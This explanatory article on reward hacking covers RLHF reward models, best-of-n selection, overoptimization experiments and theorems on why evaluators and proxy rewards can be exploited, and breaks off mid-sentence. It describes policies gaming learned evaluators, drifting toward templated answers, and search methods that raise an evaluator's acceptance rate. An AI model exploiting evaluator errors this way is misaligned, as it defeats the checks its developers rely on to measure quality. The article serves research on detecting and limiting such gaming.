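# Do ensembles, adversarial training, online updates and limits on the policy escape the theorems that say evaluators can always be exploited?

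## How optimizing against a learned evaluator finds its errors

In machine learning, reward hacking occurs when an AI system's score from an imperfect evaluator rises without a matching gain in the quality its designers want. It comes from a common training method in which developers build an evaluator to score outputs for them, then adjust the system to raise its scores. They use this method because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary.

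An evaluator is anything that scores or accepts outputs during training or selection, such as a reward model learned from human choices, a second language model acting as judge, a suite of software tests, or a human rater. The policy is the model whose outputs developers are trying to improve. The true reward is the quality they want, which the evaluator only approximates. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey training with human preferences, AI judges and programmatic checks, and find the same weakness in all three. The evaluator gives many different behaviors the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score equally.

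### Training a reward model from choices

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT. Raters see a prompt and two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers then have to turn a large pile of such choices into a number for each answer. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives in full. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of one answer winning against another depends only on the difference between their scores:

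$$P(y_1 \text{ wins against } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The prompt is $x$, the answers are $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $r$ is the score. Answers with equal scores have even odds of winning. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance of winning, and one that leads by two points has an 88 percent chance.

The reward model is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over the dataset:

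$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. The loss is near zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. The loss is also computed only on the pairs in the dataset. The reward model still scores answers unlike any the raters saw, but no one has checked those scores against human choices.

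### Two ways of raising the score

In reinforcement learning the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters toward the answers with higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, so the full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

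The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the output distribution of the policy $\pi$ has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Now write the score as true reward plus error, $r = r^* + \varepsilon$. The exponential splits into $e^{r^*/\beta}$ times $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, and the optimal policy favors an answer for its error exactly as much as for its quality. With $\beta = 0.5$, an overestimate of one point multiplies an answer's relative weight by about 7.4, whatever the answer is worth.

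Best-of-n leaves the parameters alone. The system draws $n$ answers from a fixed policy and returns the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x,y), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

This too moves the output distribution, by at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which comes to about 6 nats for $n = 1{,}000$.

### Why the highest score brings errors with it

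*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a worked example. A language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a small reward model with 12 million parameters selected from larger and larger sets of its answers. A reward model 500 times that size scored the same answers, and its score stands in for the true reward. The error is the small model's score minus the large model's. Figures are rounded.

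| Answers drawn | Answer selected | True reward (stand-in) | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.52 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.03 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.48 | −0.25 | 0.23 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | −0.15 | +0.81 | 0.65 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | −0.34 | +1.23 | 0.90 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.27 | +0.63 | 0.90 |
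| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.55 | +0.40 | 0.95 |

With ten draws, the highest-scoring answer is right, even though its score is too low. With thirty or more, the highest-scoring answers are wrong, and their scores are too high. An answer can score highest because it is good or because it is overrated, and a larger pool contains more answers of both kinds. In the last row, the large model used as the stand-in scores the pothole above the sponge, so it makes errors too. Results for a single question are noisy, and the trend is much clearer in averages over many prompts.

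Gao and colleagues also work out the simplest general case. Suppose that true reward and error are independent, normally distributed and centered on zero. Then the expected true reward of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every extra point of score is error, but the true reward still goes up whenever the score does. Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mostly because the policy's answers move out of the range of the training data. Suppose longer answers were always better among the pairs the raters saw. The reward model then learns that longer is better, and optimization lengthens the answers past the point where length helps. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call this a "semi-adversarial dynamic",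 in which the preference data stay fixed while optimization shifts the policy toward answers where errors are more likely.

A policy can exploit an evaluator's errors without intending to deceive. In best-of-n, the policy never changes and never receives a score, so it cannot have learned anything about the evaluator, and the exploitation comes entirely from the selection rule. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that, for optimizers in general, keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate probability on an evaluator's mistakes, even if nothing represents those mistakes. Gao and colleagues judged their own models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but the true reward still fell.

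Some errors do no harm. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, as Wahi notes, so best-of-n picks the same answer as it would with the true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, for policy-gradient methods (the family of algorithms that RLHF normally uses), some errors that change the ranking of policies are harmless or even useful, while some that preserve the ranking slow training down. Errors do damage when they create an exploit, meaning an output or kind of output that the evaluator scores far above its true reward and that the optimizer can reach.

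### The gold-reward method

Overoptimization is optimization past the point where the true reward begins to fall while the evaluator's score still rises. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score is a flawed measure of the true reward.

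Finding the turning point requires measuring the true reward throughout training, and collecting that many human labels costs too much. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the workaround that most later experiments copy. They replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and recorded the gold score along the way.

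The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the rate of early improvement and $\beta$ is the strength of the effect that later reverses it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Beyond that point, the selected answers are worse than a random draw from the policy. The proxy score kept rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n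 = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and the decline was smooth enough to forecast. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The size of the policy made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

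The study is now dated, since its models belonged to the GPT-3 series. It measured only the gap between a proxy and the gold model, not the further gap between rater labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that reward models correlate with one another, so results with a synthetic gold model might not carry over to human raters.

The pattern has held up with newer models. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how far more preference data raises the peak, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let $n$ run up to 8,192. The highest gold score each proxy reached grew as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40 percent over this five-hundredfold increase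 in data. (For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fits about as well.) They also prove that in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, no procedure for using the comparisons can beat this order of growth.

The effect also occurs without a learned reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to judge each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they graded the model's answers to a separate medical benchmark with both the training judge and a stronger judge that cost twenty times as much. The stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores kept rising, to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell about 22 points from their peak within 600 steps. A constant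 bias in either judge could not explain why one set of scores fell while the other rose, because it would shift that judge's scores by the same amount throughout. Yang and colleagues concede that a bias that changes with the policy could explain it, so they also examined the answers and found that they had drifted toward templates.

### The fixed evaluator and four ways around it

Yang and colleagues attribute this exploitation to criteria that never change. Once the policy learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary and collects the points for "well-organized", each later step rewards the habit again and reinforces it. The experiments with gold models also keep the proxy frozen while the policy changes. This fixed-evaluator premise also underlies several inevitability theorems, which show that every evaluator meeting certain conditions has errors of a specified kind.

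If every fixed evaluator has exploits, developers can still combine evaluators, harden them with adversarial training, update them online, or restrict the policy. Each remedy might remove a condition that the theorems need, or it might only make exploits rarer and harder to find. The practical measure is residual exploitability, meaning the exploits that a search can still find after the remedy and the effort the search takes.

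An ensemble combines the scores of several evaluators into one, in the hope that they do not all overrate the same answers. Adversarial training searches for exploits of an evaluator and retrains it on the ones it finds. An online update retrains the evaluator on the current policy's outputs, between or during training runs, so that its training data stay current as the policy changes. Restricting the reachable set leaves the evaluator unchanged and limits which policies or outputs the optimizer can reach, most often through the KL penalty.

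## What the geometric theorems on adversarial examples prove

The best-known inevitability theorems come from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a label to each picture. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change its label, such as a photo of an ox altered so that a classifier labels it a traffic light. By 2018 researchers had proposed many defenses, and others had quickly broken most of them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved that for some kinds of data no defense can work. Their theorem also applies to evaluators, because a test suite that accepts or rejects programs is a classifier with two labels, and a reward model becomes one once someone picks a cutoff for its score.

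### The proof on a sphere

The simplest version places every input on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. The classifier divides this surface into regions, one for each label. An attacker may move a point along the surface by up to $\varepsilon$ (here a distance, not the error in a score).

Some label $c$ has a region that covers at most half of the sphere, because two regions cannot both cover more than half. A point of class $c$ is safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no move of at most $\varepsilon$ changes the label. Safe points therefore lie inside the region for $c$, more than $\varepsilon$ away from every point outside it.

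Everything outside the region covers at least half of the sphere. Widen this outside part by adding every point within $\varepsilon$ of it, and only the safe points are left over. The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere limits how many there can be. Among all sets that cover at least half of the surface, a half-sphere gains the least from widening, and a half-sphere widened by $\varepsilon$ covers at least this share of the surface:

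$$1-\left(\frac{\pi}{8}\right)^{1/2} e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

On a globe of radius 1, extending the northern half by 0.1 past the equator raises its share of the surface from 50 to 55 percent. On a sphere of the same radius in 1,001 dimensions, it raises the share to at least 99.6 percent. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to one, so with 1,001 coordinates a typical coordinate is about 0.03 in size, and nearly every point lies within 0.1 of any given equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In a space with this property, any set that is not too small lies close to almost every point.

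The last step allows for classes that are not spread evenly. Let $V_c$ be the highest density of class $c$, as a multiple of the even density. A patch that covers a share $\delta$ of the sphere then holds at most $V_c\,\delta$ of the class. So the classifier mislabels a random point of class $c$, or an attacker can change its label by a move within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

$$1-V_c\left(\frac{\pi}{8}\right)^{1/2} e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

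With $n = 1001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the exponent is −5 and the bound is $1 - 0.0042\,V_c$. A class spread evenly over a thousandth of the sphere has $V_c = 1000$, so the bound is negative and therefore vacuous.

| Share of the sphere the class covers evenly | $V_c$ | Guaranteed failures, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Guaranteed failures, $\varepsilon = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
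| Half | 2 | 99.2% | over 99.99% |
| A hundredth | 100 | 57.8% | 99.9% |
| A thousandth | 1,000 | none | 99.2% |
| A millionth | 1,000,000 | none | none |

A class with $V_c = 1$ overlaps every other class, so no classifier could label it well even without an attacker. If two classes split the sphere between them, each has $V_c = 2$, and the guarantee barely changes. For $V_c = 1000$, a slightly longer move restores the guarantee. A class can escape the guarantee at every small $\varepsilon$ only if its density grows exponentially with the dimension.

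### Every function that labels the space

Once the data and $\varepsilon$ are fixed, the bound holds for every way of dividing the sphere into measurable regions, whether a neural network, a committee or a person assigns the labels. It therefore still applies if a developer responds to an exploit by replacing the evaluator, including with an ensemble that returns one verdict or an adversarially trained version of the original.

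The theorem proves that every evaluator has altered inputs that change its label, but not that any single altered input works against every evaluator. Changing the evaluator during training may therefore stop the exploits found so far from working, even though each new version has its own. The bound is also only a minimum level of vulnerability. A careless evaluator can be far more vulnerable, so improving it can still help until it reaches that minimum.

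Images do not lie on a sphere. With pixel values between 0 and 1 they lie in a cube, and Shafahi and colleagues proved a second theorem for that case. Let $U_c$ be the highest density of the class in the cube. For ordinary straight-line distance, the probability of failure is at least

$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The formula includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which found a misprinted exponent in the original statement. The formula does not depend on the dimension $n$, but the diagonal of the cube has length $\sqrt{n}$, so a fixed move becomes smaller relative to the diagonal as $n$ grows. With $U_c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee is 99.3 percent, and in 10,000 dimensions a move of that size is one percent of the diagonal.

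Another version limits how many coordinates the attacker may change, but not by how much. If the attacker may change $k$ of them, the bound is $1 - 2U_c\,e^{-k^2/n}$. With 10,000 coordinates and an evenly spread class, changing 300 is enough for 99.98 percent of points.

### Premises and ways out

The theorems rest on three premises and leave one matter open:

- The classifier gives every point a label, including points that resemble nothing in the data.
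- Each class is spread out, so that $V_c$ or $U_c$ stays moderate.
- The attacker can move to any point within $\varepsilon$, even one that no natural process would produce.
- The proofs show that adversarial examples exist and give no method for finding them.

Shafahi and colleagues list several ways a classifier might escape their result. Real images may lie on a low-dimensional surface inside the cube, where the density is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. They partly rule this out by adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the surface some volume, so the theorem applies to the noisy images. Compressing inputs to fewer dimensions, such as by JPEG encoding, could help if it neither makes the classes much denser nor reduces accuracy. A classifier might also answer "I don't know", or adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to compute.

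Their experiments suggest that vulnerability to attack depends on how spread out each class of images is, rather than on the number of dimensions. They enlarged handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset by copying each pixel into a block, and proved that this doesn't change the fundamental limit on robustness if the attacker is allowed correspondingly larger changes. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with small color photos from CIFAR-10, which have 3,072. The photos were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Neighboring pixels are less alike in photos, so the classes are more spread out.

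### Which mistakes the theorem guarantees

For an evaluator with two verdicts, the theorem covers the verdict whose region takes up at most half of the space. If the evaluator accepts more than half of all possible outputs, that verdict is rejection. If bad outputs are also spread out, the evaluator accepts almost all of them, either as they are or after a small change, and reward hacking depends on errors of this kind.

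Most evaluators accept only a small share of possible outputs. A test suite, for example, rejects nearly every possible string of characters. Because the accepted region is the smaller one, the theorem guarantees only that an attacker can push good outputs into the rejected region. That wastes good work but gives a policy nothing to exploit. To exploit the evaluator, a policy would have to get bad outputs into the small accepted region, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can.

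Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a version that works for small targets and for any concentrated space. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of the space that can lie farther than $b$ from a set covering at least half of it. If a target's share is larger than $\alpha(b_1)$, then more than half of the space lies within $b_1$ of the target. Otherwise, the points farther than $b_1$ from the target would cover at least half of the space, and at most a share $\alpha(b_1)$ could lie farther than $b_1$ from them. The target is larger than that, so part of it would lie within $b_1$ of those points, which is a contradiction. Because more than half of the space is within $b_1$ of the target, all but at most a share $\alpha(b_2)$ is within $b_1 + b_2$ of it.

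On the 1,001-dimensional sphere, a first move of about 0.16 and a second of 0.1 are enough to reach a target covering one millionth of the surface from 99.6 percent of all points. The total is 0.26, and it rises only to 0.30 for a target covering one billionth. The distance grows slowly as the target shrinks because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of the target's size. But if the share of the surface that the evaluator accepts halves with each added dimension, the total is about 1.3, close to the distance of about 1.6 between two random points. A very strict evaluator can escape the theorem in this way.

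A change that moves an output into the acceptance region may not be an exploit, because it may have made the output good. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compare three definitions of an adversarial example. The first requires only that the classifier's answer change, the second that the new answer differ from the original input's true label, and the third that it differ from the altered input's true label. The definitions nearly coincide for images, since a tiny change to a picture of a dog leaves a picture of a dog, but they differ for programs, where changing one character can fix a bug. Only the third definition guarantees that the evaluator is wrong about the output it receives.

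Mahloujifar and colleagues use that last definition, and their argument works for any undesired set. The target can therefore be the exploits themselves, meaning bad outputs that the evaluator accepts. Suppose an output has $n$ positions filled independently of one another, and exploits make up a share $\mu$ of all outputs. Then the share of outputs that lie within $b$ changed positions of an exploit is at least

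$$1-\frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu}$$

If outputs have 10,000 positions and one output in a thousand is an exploit, changing at most 340 positions is enough to turn 99 percent of outputs into exploits. A small error rate therefore makes nearly every output vulnerable, but the theorem applies only if the error rate is above zero.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives lower bounds on error under attack that hold even for classifiers with no ordinary errors. If an attacker can move inputs from two different classes to the same point, no label for that point can match both originals, and the more such pairs the data contain, the higher the unavoidable error. This argument counts a verdict as an error if it differs from the original input's true label, so for programs the errors also include verdicts that are correct for the altered version.

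### Refusing to judge

An evaluator that can answer "I don't know" doesn't have to label the strange regions between natural outputs. Shafahi and colleagues accept that this escapes their theorems, but point out that an attacker could still degrade the classifier by pushing images into the "don't know" region.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows that the option to refuse gains little if refusing a normal input counts as an error. If a detector labels clean inputs correctly and, for every altered input within $\varepsilon$, either refuses or gives the right label, it can be turned into a classifier that never refuses and is correct whenever the attacker moves the original by at most $\varepsilon/2$. When the detector refuses an input, the classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and copies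 that label. The search succeeds because the original is in range. Whatever it finds lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, where every label the detector gives is correct.

The resulting classifier is robust at half the distance, though the search is usually too slow to run. Any geometric limit on classifiers therefore also applies to detectors at twice the distance. In the worked example with $V_c = 1$, every classifier fails on 99.6 percent of some class at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so every detector fails on the same share of some class at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Tramèr also checked 14 published detectors against this result. The robustness claimed for 12 of them would have implied a classifier far better than any known, and later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

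The remaining option is to let the evaluator refuse good inputs as well. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove for a two-class problem that gaining robustness this way reduces performance on normal inputs, however the designer chooses the region of refusal. In a different model, *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves that classifiers able to abstain can resist arbitrarily large changes within a random subspace of their internal features. Tightening the threshold for abstaining makes this defense more likely to succeed but also leads the classifier to refuse more natural inputs.

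Abstention is less of a problem in training than in most uses of a classifier. A car has to act on every road sign, but best-of-n can discard any answer on which the evaluator abstains and keep another. Treating abstention as rejection makes the evaluator stricter, so bad outputs must change more to be accepted and more good outputs go unrewarded.

### From existence to search

An exploit that is too hard to find would do little harm, but *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) largely rules out this protection for inputs whose positions are independent. If the classifier has a constant error rate, a polynomial-time algorithm can turn almost any input into one that the classifier mislabels by changing only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ positions. The algorithm needs no access to the classifier's internals.

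The attack needs to query the true labels as well as the classifier's, and a policy in training cannot query the true reward. But the underlying theorem applies more generally, to any yes-or-no function that returns "yes" on a constant share of inputs. An optimizer with access only to the evaluator's verdicts could therefore use the same method to raise its acceptance rate to nearly one. The method does not select for bad outputs over good ones, so how much of the gain is exploitation depends on what the evaluator accepts. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends the attacks to other distances and to random processes whose steps may depend on earlier ones, but it leaves open whether robust classifiers exist for images or voice.

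### Whether real data are spread out

Shafahi and colleagues could not determine the limit for natural images, because nobody knows the exact distribution of those images. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the limit from samples. They looked for a set of images that made up the same share of the distribution as a good classifier's errors, and that an attacker could reach from as few other images as possible. A classifier that made all its mistakes inside that set would be about as robust as the geometry allows.

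They compared the result with a well-known adversarially trained classifier from 2018. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, attacks succeeded against the classifier on 10.70 percent of images, and the estimated limit was 8.28 percent. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, those rates were 52.96 and 29.21 percent. Geometry could therefore account for most of the classifier's weakness on MNIST but only a little over half of it on CIFAR-10. Even the 29 percent may be too high, since a better search could find a more compact set. But the search finds only a set of images, and it may be infeasible to train a classifier that errs on exactly those images.

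Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its members in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. They call such data "concentrated", but this is different from concentration of measure, which makes robustness harder to achieve. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such data "localized" instead.

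A robust classifier exists if the classes are localized and also well separated. Localization alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region. The classifier gives each class its own region plus a margin of $\varepsilon$ around it. Pal and colleagues built an example on the sphere in which one class lies within 0.1 of a single point, with a density that rises without limit toward that point. $V_c$ is then infinite, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous, and a flat cut through the sphere separates the two classes robustly. The existence proof gives no general method for training such classifiers.

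Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then tested whether real images are localized, using photos of vegetable seeds, photos of food, and AI-generated pictures. They estimated the volume of a box around each class and found that it shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. Putting the measured values into the cube theorem gives a probability below zero, so the theorem predicts nothing about these images. Yet attacks became easier at higher resolution. The researchers trained 192 networks with various defenses and measured the smallest change that made each network mislabel 90 percent of the images it had labeled correctly. As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change per pixel for the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold on food and more than twentyfold on generated pictures.

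Forcing one particular label, which is closer to what an exploit needs, took a mean squared change 2.2 to 3.9 times as large on average as causing any wrong label, or roughly one and a half to two times the distance. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and resolution, but attacks still worked on every network. The networks are vulnerable even where the theorem does not apply, and the cause is still an open question.

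### From images to text and agent behavior

For text, the natural distance is the number of changed tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads and writes. The closest theorems assume that positions are independent, which is far from true of language. Tokens drawn independently produce gibberish, while fluent text makes up a tiny fraction of all possible strings and is probably localized. The extension to random processes fits a language model better, since the model draws each token based on the ones before it. But changing one token changes what the model is likely to write next, so a few interventions can produce a very different text.

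Some evaluators also limit how much a small edit can change the score. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes a defense that hides each token with probability $\beta$, scores the remaining text from 0 to 1, and averages the scores over many random maskings. If an attacker changes $d$ tokens, the average can shift by at most $1-\beta^d$, because the mask hides every change with probability $\beta^d$. At $\beta = 0.9$, changing three tokens can shift the average by at most 0.27, and changing twenty can shift it by up to 0.88. For the 340 changes in the earlier example, the bound is nearly 1, so it rules out almost nothing. The evaluator also has to judge each text from about a tenth of its tokens, which must make it less accurate.

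The theorems also assume an attacker that edits a given answer within a distance $\varepsilon$. Optimization instead changes which answers a policy tends to write, and can move it far from where it began, which gives it more room than the theorems allow. The policy is more limited in another respect. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only outputs that the policy sometimes produces, and best-of-n can choose only among the answers drawn, so an exploit one edit away from a normal answer is harmless if the policy never writes it.

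The geometric theorems fit agents even less well. An agent that edits files or browses the web produces a sequence of actions and results, but the environment supplies the results, so the agent cannot set every coordinate freely. There is also no agreed distance between two such sequences, and without one neither $\varepsilon$ nor the density of a class has a definite value. Theorems stated directly in terms of rewards and policies do not need such a distance.

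## What the theorems on proxy rewards prove

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare whole policies rather than individual outputs. A policy's value $J$ under a reward function is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. The designer optimizes a proxy reward function instead of the true one, so each policy has both a proxy value and a true value. Skalse and colleagues ask when a gain in proxy value can come with a loss of true value.

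### Hackable and unhackable proxies

A proxy is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its value can never lower the true value. Two kinds of proxy are always unhackable. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same value, so there is nothing to optimize. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so optimizing it also optimizes the true reward. The remaining question is whether any other proxies are unhackable.

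A robot can clean or leave alone each of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, so it has eight possible policies. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. Any policy with a higher proxy value cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and leaving the kitchen dirty loses at most 1, so the true reward can't fall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward.

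A proxy that ignores differences between rooms can also be hackable. A reward of 1 for every room is safe if the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together.

### Sets of policies with volume

The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom was unhackable with eight policies, but it becomes hackable if the robot can clean each room with any probability. Suppose the robot starts at 0.5 for every room, then raises the attic's probability by 0.01 and lowers the kitchen's by 0.1. The proxy value rises by 0.01, while the true value falls by 0.09. The proxy value still rises and the true value still falls if both changes are a thousand times smaller, so keeping the robot very close to its starting policy doesn't make the proxy unhackable.

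Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If a set of policies contains an open set, meaning a region with room to move a little in every direction, then every unhackable proxy on it is either trivial or equivalent to the true reward. The proof rests on the fact that value is linear in what a policy does:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later visits counting for less. For a model that gives one answer to one prompt, these counts are the probabilities of the possible answers. Each reward function has a direction in which value rises fastest. Unless the directions for the proxy and the true reward coincide, some step raises the proxy value and lowers the true one, and in an open set a small enough step of this kind is always possible. If the directions coincide, the two functions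 rank all policies in the open set the same way, and because value is linear in the counts, they also agree across the whole set.

Discarding bad policies doesn't avoid the theorem. The remaining policies still contain an open set if we keep only those whose proxy value is within some margin of the maximum, only those that are nearly deterministic, or only those within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every answer some probability. A KL limit can keep the loss of true reward small, but how small depends on how often very large errors occur in the proxy.

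Like the geometric bounds, the theorem holds however the designer built the proxy, so averaging several reward models or retraining one on its exploits doesn't escape it. But the theorem compares two fixed functions, so it doesn't cover a proxy that changes during training. It also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

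### Finite sets of policies

For a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every ranking of one policy above another. Two policies must tie before their ranking reverses, and with finitely many policies there is a first tie. The reward function at that point gives equal value to at least two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it has not yet reversed any ranking.

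*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement. With only two policies, a proxy can rank them in the same order as the true reward, in the opposite order or as equal, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. These are also the only options whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, because a tie between any two policies with different visit counts then makes every policy tie. The corrected theorem excludes this case, which rarely matters in practice.

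The answer therefore depends on whether the set of policies has volume. For infinite sets without volume, it varies from set to set. A neural network stores its parameters at finite precision, so it can express only finitely many policies, and the more hopeful theorem, for finite sets, applies. This is of little help to a designer, because the construction starts from the true reward, which nobody can write down. The proxy may also simplify the true reward very little. In an environment with two situations and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy could ignore the difference between only one pair of the four deterministic policies without becoming trivial or reversing a ranking.

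### Learned world models

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what follows each action. When developers train a policy inside one, the policy's score depends on the simulated results, so an error in the simulator works like an error in an evaluator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the same test to define exploitability: a world model is exploitable if there are two policies that the simulator and the real environment rank in opposite orders.

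The earlier proof doesn't apply to world models, because value is linear in the reward but not in a model's predictions. The new proof relies on value being a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If two such functions rise in the same direction throughout a small region, they must rank policies identically everywhere. Every world model is therefore exploitable on any set of policies with volume, unless it is trivial or ranks all policies correctly. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a special case.

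A useful safe proxy is no longer guaranteed to exist for every finite set of policies. The counterexample is mild, though, because every possible world model ranks its three policies in the same order, so no exploitation can occur there.

The same work also measures how large a reversal can be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real environment give to any set of next states. A reversal in which both disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ is impossible as long as the policy plans no further ahead than

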